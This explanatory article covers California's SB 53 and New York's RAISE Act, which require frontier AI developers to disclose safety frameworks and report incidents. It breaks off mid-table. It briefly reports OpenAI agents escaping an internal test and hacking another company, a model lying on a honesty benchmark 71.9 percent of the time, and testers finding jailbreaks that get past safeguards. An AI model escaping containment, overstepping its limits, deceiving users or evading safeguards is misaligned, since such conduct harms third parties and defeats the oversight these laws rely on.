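# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: compulsory disclosure by frontier AI developers to state governments

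## How disclosure to government was voluntary, and how two states made it a duty

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are American state laws that require the largest AI developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. California enacted SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, developers must publish documents about their safety practices, send other documents to a state office in confidence, and report certain serious incidents to that office within days. Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet.

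Both laws concern frontier models, which are the most capable foundation models at any given time. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data so that it can serve many purposes, from writing software to analyzing scientific results. Models have become more capable largely because developers have used more computing power to train them, so both laws identify frontier models by the number of computing operations used in training. The heavier duties fall on developers with large revenues.

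A developer learns things about a frontier model that outsiders cannot easily find out. Its staff choose the training data, test whether the model can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and often use it inside the company before customers can. A government agency mostly reads what the company decides to publish afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws a parallel with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, repeats the parallel and adds two problems with model cards, the documents that developers customarily publish with a new model. The cards vary so much in depth that readers may wrongly take one model to be safer than another, and they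 cover only released models, while the most serious risks may appear well before release.

A government can narrow this gap by testing models itself through a public testing institute. The institute's scientists evaluate AI models, for instance by measuring how much help a model gives with a cyberattack, and discuss the findings with the developer. After October 2023, the United States founded the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department. Britain has its own institute. An institute needs the developer to give it access to a model before release, and the American institute got that access by asking developers for it.

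### Promises and agreements, 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced commitments alongside President Biden. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to report publicly on the systems' abilities and limits. They also promised to share information with one another and with governments about managing risk, including about attempts to get around safeguards.

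These were general promises about conduct. The published text contains no deadline, no office to receive reports and no event that would trigger one. The companies also did not agree on a common series of tests, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), so two companies could both keep their promises and still give the government results it could not compare.

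The testing agreements of the following summer were more definite. On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlines the terms, under which the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after release, study their capabilities and risks with the company, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. This let government scientists examine the models themselves, which no written report can replace. But Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the memoranda were not legally binding. They covered two companies, and either could stop cooperating without breaking a law.

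### The federal reporting order and its revocation

For about a year, the federal government could also compel disclosure. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models (Federal Register, 2023). The provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that allows the President to demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defense.

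Under the order, a company had to describe its current and planned training of such models and how it protected that work from intruders. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training and that anyone needs to run a copy, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. Until federal guidance on such testing existed, the results had to include any tests on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

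The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) set out the department's proposal for regular reporting. Each quarter, a company would notify the department of any training run above 10^26 computing operations that it had carried out or planned to carry out in the next six months. The department would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Neither state law gives officials such advance notice of individual training runs, or the red-team test results themselves.

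It is hard to tell how much the government learned this way. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models or clusters, and acknowledged that the model threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. The Defense Production Act also keeps such filings confidential. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), the public knew little about how the exchanges had worked in practice when the order ended. Some of Donald Trump's backers had nonetheless attacked the exchanges. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, warned that the United States would hamper itself with onerous regulation while China pressed ahead.

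A new president could also abolish the reporting requirements alone, because Congress had never specifically voted for AI reporting. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and the requirements ended at once, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Testing by agreement continued. In Executive Order 14409 of 2026, Trump again chose a voluntary arrangement for overseeing advanced models, without licensing or compulsory clearance before release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.

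### California: SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature had already tried to go much further than disclosure. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to carry out a full shutdown. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance. The state's Attorney General could have demanded unredacted records, and a new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have written rules and auditing standards. Fines could have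 reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

The bill's supporters wanted binding safeguards in place before a disaster. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, called the bill the country's most promising chance to put guardrails around AI development in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Eight members of Congress from California opposed the bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical" (Mission Local, 2026). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's place as the global center of the industry.

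Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill determined which models to regulate. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. Newsom did accept that the state should act before a catastrophe, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not, but he wanted a law better grounded in evidence. The same day, his administration announced that it had enlisted leading researchers to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

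The argument over the veto reopened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test and hacked another company. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the state could have been setting up mandatory audits by then. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. Wiener was defending his own bill, and nobody can show that an auditor would have caught the problem. Calvin's claim is more modest and easier to accept, since SB 1047 provided for audits and the law that replaced it does not.

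### The California Report and SB 53

The researchers Newsom had enlisted formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025. The report endorsed no bill, but legislators could use it to answer the governor's demand for evidence.

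Bommasani and colleagues argued that sensible policy cannot wait for observed harm, because early choices about a technology tend to become hard to reverse. They also counted simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence. But developers hold much of the evidence about AI and had not settled on common norms for publishing it, so the first task of policy is to get it disclosed. Under the approach they called "trust but verify", a government can rely on the industry's expertise and require companies to publish what they know, provided that someone else can check it. For this they proposed outside evaluators, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events after release, since even perfect safety rules will not prevent every accident.

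SB 53 at first covered whistleblower protections at AI companies and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On 9 July 2025, shortly after the US Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal budget bill, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a disclosure law. They would require large developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* said the amendments would write into law what leading developers had already promised voluntarily, so that all of them would compete on the same terms.

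Anthropic, the only frontier developer listed as a supporter in the committee's analysis, made the same case. It told the committee in a letter that it would prefer a federal law but expected AI to advance before Washington reached a consensus. Anthropic and several rivals already published safety frameworks and detailed model cards. Without a legal duty, it argued, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on such disclosure to compete. This is a good argument for making the practice permanent, but it also implies that a company already publishing these documents would have little to add when the law took effect.

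The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection passed an earlier version of the bill by ten votes to none. Industry groups objected to much of the bill, and the legislature gave way on several points. According to the committee's analysis, the amendments answered "opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Employees kept whistleblower protection, but contractors, who include many outside testers, lost it. Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks of using their own models internally, instead of publishing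 the assessments. The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

CalChamber and two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still opposed the bill unless the legislature changed it further. They considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also worried that hackers or foreign adversaries would obtain the confidential summaries. Their main complaint, which Newsom had made about SB 1047 a year earlier, was that the bill singled out large developers. They pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small developer could build an influential and possibly risky model, and that the California Report had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

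SB 53 did not meet that objection. It kept SB 1047's computing threshold and added a revenue test, so it reaches no further down the market than the bill Newsom had vetoed. It dropped the earlier bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and audits, its ban on releasing dangerous models, and its supervisory board. Instead, it requires the companies it covers to put information in writing, publish or file it, and be truthful about it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

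### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature had meanwhile passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Assemblymember Alex Bores had introduced it with a memo listing four things an AI company should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who point out risks, and disclose major security incidents. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that earlier amendments removed two of these, the annual outside audit and the whistleblower section. Bores's office considered most of the whistleblower section a duplication of existing New York labor law.

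The version of the RAISE Act that both houses of New York's legislature approved in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing any model they had found to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

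Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the RAISE Act. A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate chapter amendments, in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless the legislature replaced its whole text with California's. Bores negotiated a compromise, and Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. Her stated reason for seeking changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the second bill on 27 March 2026.

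The rewritten act follows California's definitions and most of its duties. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of what the legislature had approved, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It no longer covers distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one). Bores managed to keep the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. New York also went further than California on supervision. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) will administer the act and can write further rules, and the large developers will pay for the office.

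SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all included audit requirements at some point, but none of those requirements became law. California and New York adopted the California Report's case for disclosure but left out its best-known means of verification, so officials in both states start from the developer's own account.

In the table, a frontier developer is a company above the computing threshold, and a large frontier developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

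| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
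| File confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers, to Cal OES | Large frontier developers, to the DFS office |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers, to Cal OES within 15 days | All frontier developers, to the DFS office within 72 hours |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns | Large frontier developers | No such duty |
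| File a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay toward supervision | No such duty | Large frontier developers |
| State office's annual reports on incidents begin | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

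## Who must file, and under which state's law

A company decides for itself whether California's SB 53 covers it, because the law has no registration step. The company applies two tests, one of computing power and one of revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same tests but also requires the largest developers to register with the state.

### The computing test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. A foundation model must serve many purposes, so the law does not cover a system that only forecasts the weather or predicts protein shapes, however much computing was used to train it.

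A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to train one. The computing power a company intends to use also counts, so a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these definitions almost word for word.

Engineers usually estimate the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers then count only those active parameters.

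Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 4 percent below the threshold, and the company owes neither state anything. It then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and uses another 5 × 10^24 operations. Both laws add later fine-tuning to the original run, along with reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) and any other material modification:

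9.6 × 10^25 + 0.5 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26 operations

The company is now a frontier developer.

When a developer's total is close to the threshold, whether it must file can depend on which computing it counts. Neither definition specifies whether the total includes abandoned training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training text. In the example, leaving out a fifth of the fine-tuning would bring the total back to exactly 10^26, which is not over the threshold. The laws do not require a developer to publish its count. A company that concludes it is below the threshold files nothing, and a state official would need some other reason to ask how it got its figure.

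### The revenue test

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares its controlling owner. A research laboratory with no sales of its own is therefore large if its parent company had more than $500 million in revenue, from any kind of business. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate, so its revenue does not count. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027.

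Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report contains only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. California also forbids all frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who disclose serious dangers.

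Large frontier developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about whether they do. They must file the confidential summaries and add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to each transparency report.

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must tell the public which languages its model supports, but does not have to publish any assessment of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both laws let the Attorney General seek civil penalties only from large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

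### Companies inside, outside and on the border

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. Google, Meta and xAI are likely candidates too, since all three train very large general-purpose models. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use in training, so any such list is partly guesswork.

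Foreign developers are not exempt. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A Chinese company that posts a model's weights publicly would seem to deploy the model in New York as soon as people there can download it. But the duties fall on the developer, not on a New York business that downloads and runs the model, and state officials have few ways to enforce them against a company with no office, staff or assets in the United States.

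Many such developers may not reach the threshold anyway. The industry groups cited DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. Its V3 model, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the statutory threshold.

Distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model, mostly fall outside the rules as well. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, the RAISE Act as Hochul first signed it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing. It also covered models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million. The rewritten act has no distillation clause. A company that distills its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because of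 the original model, but it does not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller one. A company that trains a small model on the outputs of a rival's frontier model may have no obligations.

It is less clear how the laws apply to companies that only fine-tune other people's models. Suppose that one company trains the model in the example above and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it. The finished model has taken 1.01 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But both laws define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used", and neither company has used more than 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, the model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to file anything about it. A court could decide otherwise, because the laws also count the original training run toward the model's total. But then a firm that made a minor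 adjustment to a very large open-weight model would become a frontier developer, which would also be an odd result.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium for the state's research institutions. SB 53's definitions contain no such exemption, so in principle a Californian university that trained a model above the threshold would be a frontier developer. It would quite possibly be a large frontier developer, since major research universities take in far more than $500 million a year.

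### Are these the right thresholds?

The main advantage of a computing threshold is that a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. The estimate also takes little effort, and for most companies the answer is obvious. In its findings, the California Legislature justified a high threshold as a way to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue test serves the same purpose, because a company needs staff to write risk assessments and quarterly summaries.

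Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, however, and a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide over time. Better algorithms and data let developers get more ability out of the same computing, so the models just below 10^26 become more capable every year. Cheaper chips also let more developers cross the threshold, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. The threshold also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers a question, although giving a model more time to work through a problem can make it noticeably more capable.

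The revenue test is harder to defend as a safety measure. A startup could raise several billion dollars, spend most of it on training and sell nothing. It would owe only the lighter duties, though its model might be as dangerous as any on the market. Revenue partly reflects how many people use a company's products, but catastrophic risk can also come from stolen weights or from a model that the company uses only internally, so low revenue is a poor reason to excuse a developer from assessing that risk. New York's original test, which the state dropped to match California's, would have dealt better with such a startup because it applied a $100 million threshold to what a developer spent on computing.

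The California legislature's findings in SB 53 acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. That is a reasonable position for a first law, provided that somebody notices when such models start to pose that risk. This will be harder to notice because developers below the law's threshold send the state no information.

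### New York's disclosure statement

New York learns which companies are large frontier developers because the RAISE Act requires them to file. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of supervision.

The statement identifies the company, every name it does business under, its main address and each of its New York offices. It also lists three contacts in order, the first of whom must answer inquiries from the DFS office and other government bodies. An official who learns of an incident outside office hours will want these contacts more than the company's safety framework.

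The ownership rules are more demanding. In New York, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of 50 percent or more. The difference partly makes sense, because federal securities law already requires investors to disclose holdings above 5 percent in listed companies. New York's rules cover ownership of the company, whereas Biden's reporting order covered ownership of a model's weights. New York also requires a new statement whenever a frontier model is transferred to a new owner.

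Otherwise the developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if any of the information changes materially. The DFS office decides on the form and can ask for further details. It must also publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact information. That list should reduce guesswork about which companies the laws cover, and Californian officials will be able to read it too. A company that registers in New York as a large frontier developer would have difficulty denying that status to Cal OES, because the two states use the same test.

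Large developers pay what the act calls pro rata shares of the office's direct and indirect costs. The act sets no amount and does not specify whether the shares are equal or depend on size. Because only a handful of companies pay, each will bear a sizable part of the costs.

If a developer fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and can also collect any unpaid share. A full year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The ban on operating without a statement and the Attorney General's separate penalties are more serious threats. The wording of the daily fine is also open to dispute, because the clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.

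New York began setting up the system in the autumn of 2026. The DFS office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported on 21 September that Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, would oversee the act's rollout as deputy director. More full-time staff were to follow within weeks and months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements,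 such as requiring developers to send it their frontier AI frameworks directly.

### Illinois and the spread of the model

Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026, becoming the third state with such a law. KPMG (2026) describes it as based on the California and New York laws. Under the law, developers of large frontier models must make public how they assess and control the risks of those models, and must notify the state of any critical safety incident. Illinois also added new requirements, so a developer's existing filings may not satisfy the law. According to Chip Dispatch, SB 315 takes effect in 2027.

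In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and endorses the mandatory transparency they share as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure instead of prescribing safety measures. It also counts against writing the 10^26 threshold into a statute, since that is a detailed rule that the technology can make outdated.

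Observers disagree about how much trouble having several state laws will cause. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls New York's act another unique state standard and notes its shorter deadline for incident reports. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard, which would let three economically powerful states shape national policy despite federal resistance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also reports signs of a consensus and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

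For California and New York, the second view seems more accurate. A developer calculates its computing and revenue once and gets the same answer under both laws. It can publish one framework for both, and if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it will also meet California's deadline. It must still file with each state separately, because sending a summary or an incident report to Cal OES does not satisfy the requirement to send one to the DFS office.

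## Publishing a safety framework and a report for each model

A large frontier developer must use its own website to publish its transparency reports and its frontier AI framework, which explains how it manages catastrophic risk. State officials therefore read the same text as everyone else. The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two statutes require identical frameworks and reports.

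### What a framework must contain

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one, but the law does not specify what the approach should be. One example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to satisfy California's law and a European code of practice.

| The developer must describe how it approaches | What OpenAI wrote |
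|---|---|
| National and international standards and industry best practices | It draws on ISO 42001, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and other sources |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control |
| Mitigations based on the results of its assessments | "Appropriate" measures, and no deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
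| Review of assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | A written justification for accepting the remaining risk, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Assessment by third parties | It "may" seek input from outside experts |
| Updates to the framework, and how it decides that a modified model needs a new report | A yearly review, and lighter evaluations "from time to time" |
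| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, access controls, monitoring and screening of staff |
| Critical safety incidents | A separate incident response plan |
| Internal governance | Legal and compliance reviews, with board committees overseeing material changes |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | It covers internal use "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight |

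The thresholds, mitigations and release decision are the core of a framework. OpenAI, for example, places a model in the second cyber tier if it can automatically carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Before release, the company runs tests that suggest whether a model may have reached a new tier. Its staff then weigh other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, and decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

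Some of OpenAI's entries commit it to very little. For example, it says it "may" consult outside experts, which doesn't oblige it to consult any. Its entry on internal use also appears narrower than the law. California's law covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight, but OpenAI applies its processes to internal models only for that one risk, and only sometimes.

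The California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in SB 53's findings. The ten items standardize the subjects of a framework, but each developer still sets its own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an older safety policy that the company still uses, addresses harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far above the legal threshold for catastrophic risk. OpenAI adopted the legal figures in its newer document, but a state official comparing two developers must still work out whether one company's second tier matches the other's.

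### Changes and redactions

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The change does not need approval from either state, and SB 53 does not define "material".

The 30-day deadline for publishing a revised framework could matter when a company changes its rules shortly before a release. Suppose a developer relaxes a threshold on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. It has met the deadline, but for three weeks outsiders would have judged the release against rules the company no longer followed. The law does not settle which version binds the company until the new one is published.

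A developer can redact both documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the full text for five years. The developer decides what to redact and does not have to send the full text to the state when it publishes.

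### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments under the framework and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow the framework. It can include all this in its model card or system card.

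OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February with a new programming model, contains much more than this minimum. It describes three tests of the model's hacking ability and explains the weaknesses of each. It also reports that hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (methods that reliably get past a safeguard) and found six that worked completely. The UK AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours. Officials could learn a good deal from such a card, but a far shorter summary would also satisfy the law, and they get the card only when the public does.

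The duty to publish a transparency report applies only to models that a developer deploys. Deployment does not include internal use or giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no report, even if thousands of employees use it.

It also depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which developers define in their own frameworks. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case from February 2026. Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A Google spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran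 on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, infers that Deep Think was already running on the new model. Google did not confirm this, and outsiders cannot check it.

### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

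SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. The developer writes its own rules, and the state sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer that breaks its rules violates the law and may face a civil penalty. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked damage to its reputation.

Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

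The exemption covers only statements. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework may have a defense for saying it complied, but the law has no similar exemption for failing to comply. The ban on false statements also covers more than the framework. A company that falsely claims to follow a second, voluntary safety policy has probably misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

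An official can compare a framework with a system card just by reading them. It is much harder to find out whether the company carried out the procedures it describes, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* predicted that California would have to rely on whistleblowers for that.

An obvious weakness of the system is that a developer can break a precise promise more easily than a vague one. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for programming. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could check a model against a numerical limit like this one. If xAI had promised only to take honesty "into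 account", the same release would have been nearly impossible to challenge.

Once the state can punish a company for breaking its own safety rules, the company has an incentive to write less definite ones. The law limits how vague they can be, since a framework with no thresholds at all would not cover the required subjects, but it does not require the thresholds to be measurable. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, counts this freedom as a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose good standards. He may well be right about legislators, but that does not remove the company's incentive.

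### What the developers published in 2026

Most of the largest developers already had safety policies when SB 53 took effect. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all revised theirs between early 2026 and that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the law's first months, critics therefore held OpenAI to its older Preparedness Framework.

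Published assessments of these policies mostly measure them against good practice in risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that regulators could also use such assessments to check whether a framework meets its legal requirements. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to testing the statute. It examines how developers change their policies and how much of the change they disclose.

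Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' policies and compared twelve pairs of successive versions, covering 710 commitments, from the seven developers that had revised theirs. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence, then classified each change by what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision. A change was announced if the reader would learn its direction, partially announced if the company named only the commitment or its general type, and silent if the company gave no hint of it.

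Anthropic's largest revision shows how the scores work. It had 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partially announced and 27 silent. The strict score counts every change that the company did not clearly announce:

(31 + 27) / 86 = 67 percent

The lenient score counts only the silent ones:

27 / 86 = 31 percent

Across all revisions that came with an account, the strict score was 64 percent and the lenient score was 30 percent. The table gives Zhu's results for five revisions that companies published after SB 53 took effect. A commitment counts as moved if it remains only in another document or in a non-binding section.

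| Revised policy | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
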